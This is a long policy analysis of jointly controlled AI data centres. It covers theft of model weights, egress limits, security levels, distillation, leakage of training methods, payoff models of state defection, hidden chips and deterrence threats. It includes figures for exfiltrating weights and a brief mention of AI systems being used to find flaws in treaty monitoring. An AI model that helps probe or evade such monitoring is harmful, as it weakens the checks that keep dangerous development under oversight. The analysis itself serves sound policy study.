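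Training a frontier model still takes a large cluster. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run on scattered machines reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that a state would have to link 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model this way, which it could hardly do in secret.

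Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training it. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released to the public in 2025, has about a trillion parameters (another name for weights). A model of about that size, with 1.05 trillion parameters, takes up 1.05 terabytes at one byte per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two ordinary eight-chip servers can hold the model with about 230 gigabytes left for the text it is working on. They would draw about 20 kilowatts, compared with 125 megawatts for a hall of 100,000 chips. Sixteen H100s is also the smallest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would monitor.

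The largest models need more hardware. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* suggests one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips for a model the size of Anthropic's Fable, which the company guesses has 6 trillion parameters. The rack has 13.5 terabytes of fast memory on its chips, so at one byte per parameter the weights would fill less than half of it. Even if the model had five times as many parameters as the company guesses, the weights would fit in three racks.

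A few racks can't support a national AI programme, so a stolen model is most useful to a state that already has some chips outside the agreement. At the speed assumed earlier, a state with 10,000 hidden H100s would need about eight years for a training run of 10^27 FLOP. With stolen weights, it could run about 600 copies of the smaller model simultaneously. It could also improve the model with further training, reaching MIRI's post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP in seven hours.

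*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who steals a model's weights can run and fine-tune the model without doing any research of their own. IFP, a Washington think tank, expects foreign states to make a special effort to steal any model that can fully automate AI research, because they could use it to train their own models.

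### Getting a terabyte out of the building

Under Plan A, the data centres would have slow connections to the outside. Such a cap on outgoing data is called an egress limit. Astral Codex Ten writes that sending a model's weights out over the network would take decades, and that guards would search people for USB drives. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* traces egress limits to a 2024 proposal by Greenblatt and notes that they are already part of ASL-3, a set of safeguards Anthropic applies to its more capable models.

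If 1.05 trillion bytes must take twenty years (about 631 million seconds) to leave, the facility can send out no more than 1.7 kilobytes a second. That is roughly 400 tokens of English text a second, at an average of about four bytes per token.

The connection is fast enough for a laboratory that only sends out its conclusions, since a 20-page report would take about half a minute. A public service would need far more capacity, because people read about five tokens a second and the connection could serve only 80 of them at a time.

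| People reading at once | Outgoing text | Time to remove 1.05 terabytes at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| **80** | 1.7 kilobytes a second | 20 years |
| **10,000** | 200 kilobytes a second | 2 months |
| **1 million** | 20 megabytes a second | 15 hours |
| **40 million, the full output of 100,000 H100s** | 800 megabytes a second | 22 minutes |

Plan A's claim is therefore believable for a closed research site, but much less so for one that serves the public. In the scenario, people all over the world use the models. A facility that pooled most of the world's inference, as the IOCCR would, could not have a limit nearly this strict.

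Better models might replace a stolen one within two years. If members needed protection for only that long, they could let ten times as much data leave each second. But an agreement that slows AI down also keeps a stolen model near the frontier for longer, so the members who most want restraint need the strictest limits. Larger files also take longer to remove, so a model with 6 trillion parameters would take nearly six times as long. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the time, usually with some loss of model quality.

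A facility that has to serve many users can check its answers instead of limiting them. A separate server re-runs a random sample and looks for answers the model would not have produced. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that this second server can work under a strict egress limit, because it needs to send out little more than its verdict. But according to *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), checking can only reduce the leakage, because a server that answers questions must always send something out.

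An egress limit does little to protect the weights without the exit searches described earlier, because someone could carry a copy out on a portable drive. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* observes that copying even terabytes of weights is trivial for someone with unrestricted access. A portable drive that writes a gigabyte a second could store the whole model in under 20 minutes.

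Forethought warns that destroying a cheater's data centres may not be enough, because the state could send its weights and methods elsewhere throughout a secret project, then start again with a large lead after losing its chips. A working egress limit would help, because only about 1.4 gigabytes, or 0.14% of the model, could leave in ten days. But 1.4 gigabytes is enough to hold all the training code and several thousand long documents explaining it.

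### Protecting the weights

In 2024 RAND, a US research organisation, published a report on securing model weights that defined five levels of security and called for much more investment than developers were likely to make. A facility at level 5 could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the world's most capable states. Later work has begun to turn that definition into building plans. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on requirements that take years to prepare for, such as construction and buying hardware. The US standards agency's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) is still a first public draft.

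Current practice falls well short of these plans. IFP judges that well-resourced state-backed groups can steal model weights today and that AI companies cannot prevent it.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a Level 5 site that only runs finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, connects them with one-way data links, and uses mathematical proofs to check the most important components. According to the report, engineers could build it now with proven technology. IFP cites RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a trial site and $277–345 million for a larger one, much less than the billions of dollars that a hall of 100,000 H100s would cost.

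The site would have limited connectivity, fixed software and few visitors, so RAND recommends it for national security and emergency response rather than general use. Fixed software would suit a joint facility, because the members could inspect it once and require everyone's signature for any change. But RAND's design is meant to keep hostile states away from the machines. In a joint facility, engineers from those states would repair the machines, so a design that meets Level 5 for one owner might not meet it when two rivals share the site.

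Encryption makes a stolen file useless to anyone without the key. Developers can keep weights encrypted whenever they are outside a trusted execution environment, the protected part of a processor discussed earlier, and a white paper from Anthropic sets out principles for running models this way. However, the security company Irregular explains that the weights inside the protected hardware are unencrypted while the model runs. Encryption therefore works well against the theft of a drive from a storeroom, but against a state that holds the building it is only as strong as the chips, and Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could resist such a state.

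Members could also divide control of the weights among themselves, as the founders would in Forethought's proposed "Intelsat for AGI". Dividing the key that decrypts the weights is safer than dividing the file, because a state with half the file might rebuild the rest for less than the cost of a whole model. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a key in 1979. Suppose the key is 7. The facility picks a secret slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. State A receives the value at *x* = 1, which is 10, and state B receives the value at *x* = 2, which is 13. Together they can see that the line rises by 3 at each step and work back to 7. State A alone knows only that the line passes through 10 at *x* = 1, and every possible key has a line that does so. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one state's value reveals nothing about the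 key.

Splitting the key protects a model in storage, but the facility has to reassemble the key whenever the model runs, so the split does little for a model that answers questions all day. A sealed copy in each capital would reassure a state that fears its partners might shut it out only if that state could open the copy without them, and then the partners would have lost control over that copy.

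The members could delete a model after using it. They might train one to look for new antibiotics, keep the list of candidates and shred the drives. A later thief would find nothing, and repeating a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take 290 days on 100,000 H100s. But deletion doesn't remove copies that someone made earlier, and nobody can prove that none exist. The model would also have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make, so some government would always ask to keep it for one more project.

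### Imitating a model from its answers

A state can get much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights, by collecting the model's answers and training its own model to produce similar ones. This technique is called distillation. Developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but it also works on a competitor's.

According to IFP, Chinese companies use the answers of American models to avoid much of the expensive reinforcement learning that produced them. IFP puts the American lead at about eight months and cites an industry estimate that stopping this practice could add roughly seven more, nearly doubling the lead. That estimate may be too high, because the companies behind such estimates want stronger action against the practice.

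Members of a joint facility would receive the model's answers legitimately, and even the 20-year egress limit would let through enough of them to train another model to imitate it. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples to imitate its R1 model. If each example were 5,000 tokens long, the full set would pass through a connection of 400 tokens a second in less than four months.

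The facility could withhold the model's intermediate reasoning and release only its final answers, which would be less useful for training another model. But outside safety researchers may need that reasoning to judge whether they can trust the model. The facility could also watch for members that ask suspiciously broad sets of questions, though a government with thousands of genuine users could save the answers those users receive.

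Control over chips is probably a better defence. IFP notes that a small model learns less from a large one than a bigger model would, so a state with little compute of its own gains less from good examples. Chip control therefore helps against a small hidden project, but much less against a member that keeps a large stock of chips at home for inference.

### Methods that fit in a conversation

Training methods are even harder to contain than answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 experts to identify 44 ways an AI developer's methods could leak. The experts rated leaks through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to give away in casual conversation. The experts counted among these the attention mechanism, which is central to almost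 every current language model.

Better methods also reduce the number of chips a cheating state needs. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute required for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. In the earlier example, a state with 10,000 hidden H100s needs eight years to train a model. If it obtained three years of such progress from the joint facility, it could train an equally capable model in about three and a half months.

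The thief would still need data, engineers and those 10,000 chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore distinguish stolen weights, which a state can use immediately, from stolen methods, which let it build new models for years. The two thefts overlap because weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

Their main remedy is to divide the work into compartments so that few people know all of it. At the highest of their five levels, nobody would work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Staff would do all their work on these methods at approved sites, accept limits on travel, and perhaps live on site. The experts agreed that such measures would be costly but disagreed about whether the extra security would be worth it.

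In a joint facility, compartments would also interfere with multi-key access. Engineers from each state have to understand what a run will do before they sign, and they can't if they see only a third of it. A state could put a different reviewer in each compartment, but the reviewers could then put the whole method together back home.

Forethought suggests making leaked methods less useful. Developers could favour methods that work only on very large clusters, and tailor the software so closely to the facility's chips that it runs badly on others. These measures would make a small secret project less efficient, but would have less effect on a state with a large cluster and enough engineers to adapt the software.

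Plan A instead publishes the research. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's co-authors, compares this policy with two that are more secretive. Its estimates assume that half of all progress comes from training compute and the other half from algorithms and data.

| Policy | Progress in algorithms and data that leaks | Weights that leak | All progress that secret projects could use | Safety-relevant information that reaches the outside world |
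|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Publish training code and algorithms** | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| **Isolate auditors, who pass on agreed findings** | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| **Isolate auditors almost completely** | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The first set of percentages comes from the plan's transparency supplement, and the rest are the co-author's own estimates. The post labels the first set as progress "defended", but the totals add up only if those percentages are the shares that leak. By these estimates, the strictest policy would keep most progress away from secret projects, though about one-seventh of the progress in algorithms and data would still leak. Under that policy, however, the public would have to trust a few isolated people to decide whether the models were safe.

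### A. Q. Khan and the Urenco centrifuges

The best-known theft from a joint programme in a sensitive technology took place at Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. He soon visited the enrichment plant at Almelo, and in late 1974 he spent 16 days there translating German reports on an advanced centrifuge into Dutch. These German secrets were at a Dutch site, and needed translating, because the partners were sharing their designs.

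Khan had already offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister after India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. A colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious and warned their employer. The Dutch authorities also had doubts, and in October 1975 the firm moved Khan away from centrifuge work. That December he left for Pakistan for good. Veerman later lost his job. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison for trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because he had not properly received the summons.

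Khan brought Pakistan centrifuge designs and the names of parts suppliers. Pakistan first enriched uranium with centrifuges in 1978 and was producing weapons-grade material by the mid-1980s. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The three governments' veto over exports did not stop an employee from taking the technology home.

The Khan case is in some ways reassuring about AI. Khan needed drawings as well as his memory, and Pakistan needed factories, special metals and several years to use both. Other governments had time to block some of its purchases, though they acted slowly. An AI method may also be out of date in two years, while centrifuge designs stay useful for decades.

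But an engineer who remembers a better training method could try it within days if his government had chips ready. A joint facility would also employ many more such people. Khan was one man working for a country outside the partnership, whereas every American and Chinese engineer in the building would eventually go home with permission. The members could forbid former staff to do AI research for a few years, but the government enforcing that rule would be the one with the most to gain from hiring them.

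Suppliers of enrichment technology later became more careful. When France replaced its old plant at Tricastin with centrifuges based on Urenco's technology, it received them as "black boxes", which its operators could run without access to the design. A joint facility could offer its finished models on similar terms, but it could not hide the details of its training runs from the states that approve them, because those states have to inspect them.

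### A copy for every member

Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory would avoid much of this by giving both countries the model, so neither would have a reason to steal it. The members could serve their own users from their own data centres, so the laboratory would not need a fast connection to the public. If the host expelled a state, that state would still have its latest copy of the model, unlike Iran in the Eurodif dispute, which was left with nothing it could use.

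Joint control of a model would end once members took copies of its weights out of the facility. The members would still decide together what to train, but each could then retrain its copy, remove the safeguards, adapt it for weapons or use it to design a successor. How much this matters depends on the kind of restraint they have agreed to. Under a capability ceiling, they could share any model that would stay well below the ceiling even after a determined attempt to improve it. A ban on military uses would depend entirely on trust or on inspecting each member's chips.

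Sharing the weights also reduces what a state loses by breaking the agreement. If its partners shut it out of the facility, a state with its own copy can keep using the current model, which it would otherwise lose that day. It loses only the later models, and its copy may help it build those for itself.

Outsiders would have more places to steal from, too. If ten members each held a copy, and each copy had a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 40%. The members would therefore still need strong security, and its effectiveness would depend largely on the least careful member.

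Plan A's compromise is to share the algorithms but not the weights. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* says that companies would have less reason to develop more capable models or do safety research if competitors could copy every advance, so it proposes large subsidies for safety research.

Forethought objects that companies would keep publishing methods deemed too dangerous to use under the agreement. A state that broke the agreement could apply all of them at once. China would also catch up with American methods and keep that knowledge if the agreement collapsed.

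Another compromise would be to release each model to the members two years after training and keep newer ones on site. Each state would be sure of getting a copy eventually, and a thief would gain at most a two-year lead in using any model. If the agreement were slowing progress as intended, the released models would not be far behind the newest, and a state might prefer to wait rather than steal. But the members would have to settle the release date before training began, because whoever was ahead at the end of the two years would have a reason to ask for a longer delay.

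## Whether joint control removes the incentive to defect or moves it

A state that waits for a model's release instead of stealing it has decided that cheating isn't worth the risk. Members of a joint facility would face the same choice about every other way of breaking the agreement, including seizing the facility and hiding chips. Blocking one of these may stop a state from cheating or may lead it to choose another.

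### A simple payoff model

Suppose a state that defects has a probability *q* of success, which would bring it a prize worth *V*. If the other members stop it, it loses *L*, for example through sanctions or destroyed chips. Staying in the agreement is worth *S*, which includes access to the joint facility's models. On average, defecting is worth *qV* − (1 − *q*)*L*, so the state defects when

*qV* > (1 − *q*)*L* + *S*

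The two sides are equal when *q* is (*L* + *S*)/(*V* + *L*). A state defects if its best route offers a chance above this break-even value.

If *V* is 100, *L* is 40 and *S* is 20, the break-even chance is 60/140, or about 0.43. These values and the chances below are invented.

| Way of defecting | Chance of success before pooling | Chance of success after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| **Train openly in national data centres** | 0.5 | 0.05 |
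| **Steal weights and run them at home** | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Seize the joint facility** | No facility exists | 0.2 |
| **Train on hidden chips** | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Before the states pool their chips, open national training is worth 30 points on average to a state, compared with 20 for complying, so the state defects. After pooling, its best way to defect is to steal model weights, which is worth only 2 points, so it complies. Pooling works here even though theft is as easy as before.

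But most of the effort spent on blocking open training was wasted. A defector would have switched to theft once open training's chance of success fell below 0.3, so reducing that chance further to 0.05 made no difference. The members would have done better to spend the money on protecting the weights.

Pooling may also increase the prize. The facility may build better models than any member could alone, and members that close their own programmes leave a successful defector with fewer competitors. If the prize doubles to 200, the break-even chance falls to 0.25. Theft is now worth 32 points, 12 more than staying in, so the state defects. The gain from defecting was 10 points before pooling, so the joint facility has made the incentive slightly stronger.

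If the members respond by cutting the chance of a successful theft to 0.1, seizure becomes the best way to defect, with a 0.2 chance of success. Seizure is worth only 8 points, so the state complies again. But if the prize were 300, seizure would be worth 28 points and the state would try it.

The members could also raise the value of staying in, *S*, or increase the loss from failure, *L*. With a prize of 200 and a 0.3 chance of successful theft, the state complies if *S* is above 32 or *L* is above about 57. Raising *S* has the advantage that nobody has to carry out a threat. But a better shared model, which gives members more reason to stay, also gives a thief more to steal.

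The prize and the penalty also differ between routes. A thief whom nobody can identify might lose only 5 points if the attempt failed. With the original prize of 100, theft would then be worth 26.5 points, enough to make the state defect. But a copy of a model that every member can already use may be worth much less than 100. If the copy were worth 50 points, the same theft would be worth only 11.5, and the state would comply.

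### What the model leaves out

States make this choice repeatedly, so the value of staying in depends on how long they expect the agreement to last. Suppose the 20 points come from ten years at 2 points each. Plan A estimates a roughly 48% chance that its agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, as Friedman points out. That is equivalent to a steady risk of about 6.3% a year, which reduces the value of staying to about 14 points. The break-even chance falls only from 0.43 to 0.39.

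A known end date could matter more. Two years before the end, only 4 points remain and the break-even chance is 0.31, barely above the chance of a successful theft. Plan A aims to finish its work around 2040, so its members would have the least left to gain from staying when they had the most chips. They might still choose not to defect if they expected a good settlement afterwards.

False alarms also make compliance less attractive. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the other members wrongly accuse a compliant state and impose the full penalty. Staying in is then worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40, or 2 points, the same as stealing weights. More sensitive monitoring can therefore weaken the incentive to comply if it catches a few more cheats but raises many more false alarms.

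A state may also defect because it expects its rival to, even if neither wants superintelligence. Suppose A would lose 100 points if B defected successfully, and could prevent this by defecting first. If A thinks there is a 15% chance that B will defect successfully, staying in is again worth only 2 points. Forethought similarly describes how a state that fears a rival's secret project may start its own to avoid being crushed.

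Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A argued about whether a shared fear of AI would keep two rival countries from defecting. One reader thought that either country could always gain power by building more capable AI than would be best for the world. In this reader's view, fear would make them agree to a lower ceiling, but each would still have a reason to break it. Another replied that countries sometimes keep commitments even when they would gain by breaking them. The first reader's argument is weaker if leaders think their own secret project could escape their control, because they would then expect to gain less from it. It is stronger if they think only their rival would be careless.

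### Hidden chips

Joint control does little against covert compute, because the facility's keys cannot control chips that never enter it. Pooling makes such chips easier to recognise as a breach, but only once someone has found them.

If governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, as Plan A estimates, about 300,000 of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would stay hidden. If those chips were as fast as H100s and worked together, they could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about three months.

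Astral Codex Ten reports that, by the planners' calculation, a project using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. A single large training run mostly applies known methods, whereas an intelligence explosion also requires a great many experiments to find better ones. In the comments on Zvi's article, one of the planners says that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the agreement, assuming the state had skilfully diverted chips in advance.

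The same planner estimates about a 10% chance that a covert project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the agreement dissolves or seriously weakens by then. In the payoff model, a 10% chance of success would tempt a state to defect only if the prize were worth more than 560 points. These are the planner's own guesses, but they suggest the agreement is much more likely to fail in some other way.

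Public evidence gives less confidence in the 98.5% figure. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, but that roughly a million chips, or 5% of the total, might stay unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is, and the large data centres in Epoch AI's catalogue hold only 15% of the chips. Governments would do better with inspectors, company records and spies, though a state that wanted to cheat would be working against them.

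Customer records omit smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute. Many of these chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres that China could easily declare. But if China chose not to declare some of them, inspectors could not use American chipmakers' sales records to find them.

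How easily others can find a hidden facility depends mostly on its size. The descriptions of cooling equipment below come from Koopmanschap and Barten, except in the top row. The times are based on the chip speed assumed earlier.

| Hidden facility | Cooling visible from outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000 H100s** | Equipment for more than 100 megawatts | 7 hours | 9½ months |
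| **10,000 H100s** | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for such a small building | 3 days | 8 years |
| **1,000 H100s** | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 79 years |
| **100 H100s** | Nothing distinctive; the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container | 9½ months | Nearly 800 years |

Power records also become less useful for finding smaller facilities. Running 10,000 H100s takes 10 megawatts, and perhaps 335 to 1,325 known data centres in the world draw more than that. A facility with 100 H100s draws about 0.1 megawatts, which puts it among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

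Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations require fewer chips, searching for hidden chips will fail before monitoring declared ones does. Investigators can usually find facilities with 10,000 H100s if nobody tries to hide them. If a state tries to hide them, facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape detection, though the largest would be hard to conceal. The 10,000 figure relies on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

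The number of chips a cheat needs therefore depends heavily on the agreement's limit. Exceeding a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP within a year takes close to 100,000 chips. One shipping container of chips is enough to exceed MIRI's ceiling of 10^24, although it would take most of a year to produce a model well below today's frontier.

Better algorithms make small facilities more dangerous. If algorithms keep becoming three times more efficient each year, then after five years about 4 × 10^24 FLOP will achieve what takes 10^27 FLOP today. A thousand H100s could do that in four months, in a building that looks like a hotel from above. Astral Codex Ten argues that agreements that don't rely on trust will become impossible once a university's hardware can train a dangerous model, so the members must get what they want from the agreement within a few decades.

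A covert project can also become harder to sustain over time. One of the AI Futures Project's readers suggests that most GPUs break after about five years of use, so the project would need a secret supply of replacements. If the members can track every new chip from the factory, they mainly have to find existing chips when the agreement begins, because any hidden stock will shrink from then on.

### Which route a defector would prefer

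The most attractive route depends on how many chips the members keep at home. The table ranks the routes from most to least attractive for a state whose partners have pooled only their training chips. The rankings are rough judgements based on the evidence so far.

| Route | Chance of success | Prize | Loss if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Train on inference chips kept at home** | High, unless inspectors or hardware limits prevent it | Large | Moderate, because the state still has its chips |
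| **Copy weights or methods and use them at home** | High for methods, lower for weights | Depends on how many chips the state has at home | Low, because nobody may know who did it |
| **Train on hidden chips** | Low, but rising as algorithms improve | Large, but slow to arrive | High, because hiding chips is clearly deliberate |
| **Seize the facility** | Low if the others can disable the chips quickly | Largest, because it includes everyone's chips | Very high, and possibly war |

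If the members also pool their inference chips, the top route disappears and stolen weights lose much of their value, because a thief then needs hidden chips to run them. Suppose the chance of copying the weights is 0.6 and the chance of running them undetected is 0.5. If these are independent, the chance of doing both is 0.3, the figure in the payoff model. Halving either chance would reduce it to 0.15. Searching for hidden chips therefore also gives some protection against theft, even if guards can't stop every copy.

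Seizure deserves more attention than its place in the table suggests. A member will rarely have a good opportunity to seize the facility, but the gain from doing so can grow quickly if the members keep adding chips.

### The danger of accumulated compute

Plan A holds back software progress while the world's stock of chips keeps growing. Forethought calls these chips dry tinder because they could make an intelligence explosion much faster if the agreement collapsed.

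The argument starts from the planners' own assumption that the stock of compute grows about fivefold each year from 2030 to 2033, which Forethought rounds to a hundredfold increase over the three years. They assume growth then slows, with the stock increasing by another factor of about 100 by 2040. They also estimate that each tenfold increase makes the explosion about five times faster. The two tenfold increases by 2033 would therefore make it 25 times (5 × 5) faster than in 2030, and the four by 2040 would make it 625 times faster, or roughly 600.

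These factors shorten a year to the two weeks and 15 hours given earlier, but they depend heavily on the assumed fivefold gain. If each tenfold increase in compute only doubled the speed, an explosion in 2040 would be 16 times faster and take 23 days.

One of Forethought's readers raised the possibility that some research steps take a fixed amount of time, which would also slow the explosion. If those steps took up a tenth of the original year, the explosion would last about 50 days in 2033, and no number of chips could bring it below 36 days. The figure of 600 would then be a large overestimate, but governments would still have only a few weeks to agree on a response.

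In the payoff model, more compute raises both the gain from defecting and the chance of success, because a faster project is more likely to finish before anyone stops it. Forethought notes that a defector could use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for flaws in the monitoring, and suggests that all AI systems should have safeguards against helping with this. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to attempt their own intelligence explosion.

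The incentive to defect would grow unevenly, because each year inside the agreement may improve a lagging state's prospects outside it. Forethought, for example, expects Plan A to bring China almost level with the United States in compute and algorithms, which would give China a much better chance of winning if the agreement ended in a race.

Whether this danger outweighs the benefits depends largely on how bad things would be without an agreement. Suppose the agreement has a 50% chance of collapsing. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% without an agreement and 2% with one that lasts, the agreement reduces the overall risk only if the risk after a collapse is below 18%. If the risk is 90% without an agreement and 20% with one that lasts, the agreement reduces the overall risk to 60% even if a collapse makes catastrophe certain. These figures are invented, but they show why Forethought considers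 accumulated compute a small drawback for someone who is already very pessimistic and a serious one for anyone else.

A joint facility creates this problem only if its members keep expanding it. The same growth in national data centres would also be dangerous, but no member could seize all the added compute by capturing one site.

### Would the victim destroy both sides' chips?

The planners answer this danger with mutually assured compute destruction. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps the United States from attacking Russia. Under an AI agreement, the same fear would discourage China from punishing a US breach, because if China destroyed American data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return.

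China could also destroy nothing, keep its data centres and join the race. Destroying the data centres would certainly and immediately harm its companies and citizens, and it might not even stop the United States, which could already have sent its weights and methods elsewhere and would have far more chips left in storage.

Suppose China has a 50% chance of a defeat worth −100 points if it races, and destruction would reduce that chance to 30% but set China back 60 points. Destruction would reduce its expected loss from defeat by only 20 points, so China wouldn't do it. If its leaders believed that the American project could kill everyone and counted that as −1,000 points, destruction would reduce the expected loss by 200 points and be worthwhile. The threat depends on what the leaders believe at the time, and they may not be the leaders who signed the agreement.

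Destroying data centres alone may not be enough, because by the late 2030s in Plan A, robots could quickly build new chip factories to supply new data centres. The plan therefore confines factories and robots to special economic zones that the rival can also destroy. Forethought points out that destroying these zones would mean destroying most of the physical economy. It notes that Nvidia has already persuaded the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger pressure against a decision on this scale.

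If a defector thinks its victim is only 25% likely to impose the 40-point penalty, its expected loss after a failed attempt falls to 10 points. The break-even chance of success then drops from 0.43 to 0.27, so stealing weights, with a 0.3 chance of success, becomes worthwhile. A victim's hesitation also makes success more likely by giving the project more time.

Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also make false alarms far more dangerous. A 1% chance of a false alarm each year would mean a nearly 10% chance of at least one over a decade. Governments can barely agree to let foreign engineers into a data hall, so they seem unlikely to accept automated strikes.

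*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a different threat, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The saboteurs don't have to give up their own data centres, so their threat is easier to believe, although the sabotaged state may still retaliate.

If a joint facility's chips are misused, a member can withhold its continue key, which stops the chips without destroying them. This threat is much more credible than a threat to wreck two economies, because withholding a key does the member little harm and is easy to reverse. But it doesn't help against hidden chips or stolen weights, and whoever seizes the chips may eventually break the locks. In those cases, the members would still depend on harsher threats.

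### Capping the hardware instead

Forethought's alternative is to ban the construction of new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. Without a growing stock of chips, a collapse of the agreement would lead to a slower intelligence explosion, and governments would have less reason to fear a sudden defection.

The main drawback is that progress through software may be less safe. Developers without enough compute to run very large models that reason in readable text may turn to smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people cannot read. Better software is also easier to steal than a data centre. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer but would start with the cap, because it is easier to add chips later than to persuade governments to destroy them.

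One of the planners has defended their choice in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement. In an agreement that allows members to destroy the added chips, the planners think it is better for progress to come mostly from more compute rather than better algorithms. They also accept that publishing every method would make companies invest less in finding new ones, because slower research is part of the purpose. But this defence depends on the threat of destruction working, which Forethought doubts.

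A reader in the same discussion proposes going further than a cap. The United States, its allies and China would destroy a large share of existing GPUs, along with the chip factories and the machines that supply them. The reader expects that if the agreement then collapsed, rebuilding the industry and training frontier models again would take 10 to 20 years. A planner replies that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make a covert project with 100,000 GPUs more dangerous. In the planner's example, talks on restarting AI development are still deadlocked in 2040, while a hidden project has improved its algorithms tenfold or a hundredfold and is a few years from automating AI research.

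The planner has a point that hidden chips would matter more if fewer chips remained. A hundred thousand hidden chips are 0.5% of today's 20.2 million, but if governments destroyed 99% of the world's chips, the hidden ones would equal about half of those that remained. The reader answered that spies would probably discover the project and that its AI would have no large robot economy to take over. Under Plan A, by contrast, a successful cheat would have plenty of data centres and robots to use.

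Having more legal chips therefore makes hidden projects less important but a collapse more dangerous. Another participant suggests a middle course called "Plan A*", which restricts the supply of compute but lets algorithms improve, and thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. A joint facility suits that approach because its members can count its chips and refuse to add more. They would still need to keep new chips from going elsewhere.

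### When the incentive shrinks, moves or grows

Joint control reduces the incentive to defect if the facility holds nearly all frontier compute and its members can disable the chips before a state that seizes them can benefit. The number of chips also has to stay roughly constant, because a growing stock would be more valuable to seize, which may offset the reduction. Members can help by sharing enough benefits that a state would lose something valuable by leaving, and by choosing penalties that a government would actually impose.

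If the members pool only their training chips, the incentive to defect mostly moves to the inference chips they keep at home. A defector can use those for training, or combine them with weights and methods copied from the facility. More guards at the joint site would do little to prevent this, so the members would get more from inspecting each other's inference chips. Even with full pooling, better algorithms will gradually move the incentive towards hidden chips.

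The incentive to defect grows if the members keep adding chips while relying on a threat that nobody is likely to carry out. It grows further if they have closed their national programmes and can't quickly restart them, because a defector would face little competition. A joint facility could then be more tempting to attack than the national data centres it replaced.

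## Which states would agree, and who would be left out

A government's decision to join a joint facility depends heavily on whether it expects to win an AI race. A state that is behind would gain access to better chips and models, and some assurance that its rival won't pull further ahead. A state in the lead would give up an advantage in return for more safety and a better view of what its rival is doing.

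### What the leader would want in return

Plan A expects China to sign because it is falling behind in AI. In the plan's scenario, the United States is well ahead in both models and chips in 2029, and its larger supply of chips keeps widening the gap. According to Astral Codex Ten, Chinese leaders would also share American worries about the speed of change, and "an enforced tie would be in their favor".

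An equal split is less attractive to a state that expects to win the race. In an invented example, the winner gets 100 points and the loser gets nothing, but both get −100 if the race ends in disaster. Pooling compute avoids the disaster and gives the two states 100 points to divide. If the United States thinks racing has a 5% chance of ending in disaster, and that it has an 80% chance of winning otherwise, then racing is worth 0.95 × 80 − 5, or 71 points. It would refuse an equal split, which is worth only 50.

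An unequal split could still work. If China agrees that it has only a 20% chance of winning, racing is worth 14 points to China, and both states gain from any deal that gives the United States more than 71 points and China more than 14. But if Chinese leaders think they have a 60% chance, racing is worth 52 points to them. The two states would then need at least 123 points between them, with only 100 to share. A deal becomes possible only if both governments put the risk of disaster at about 12% or more.

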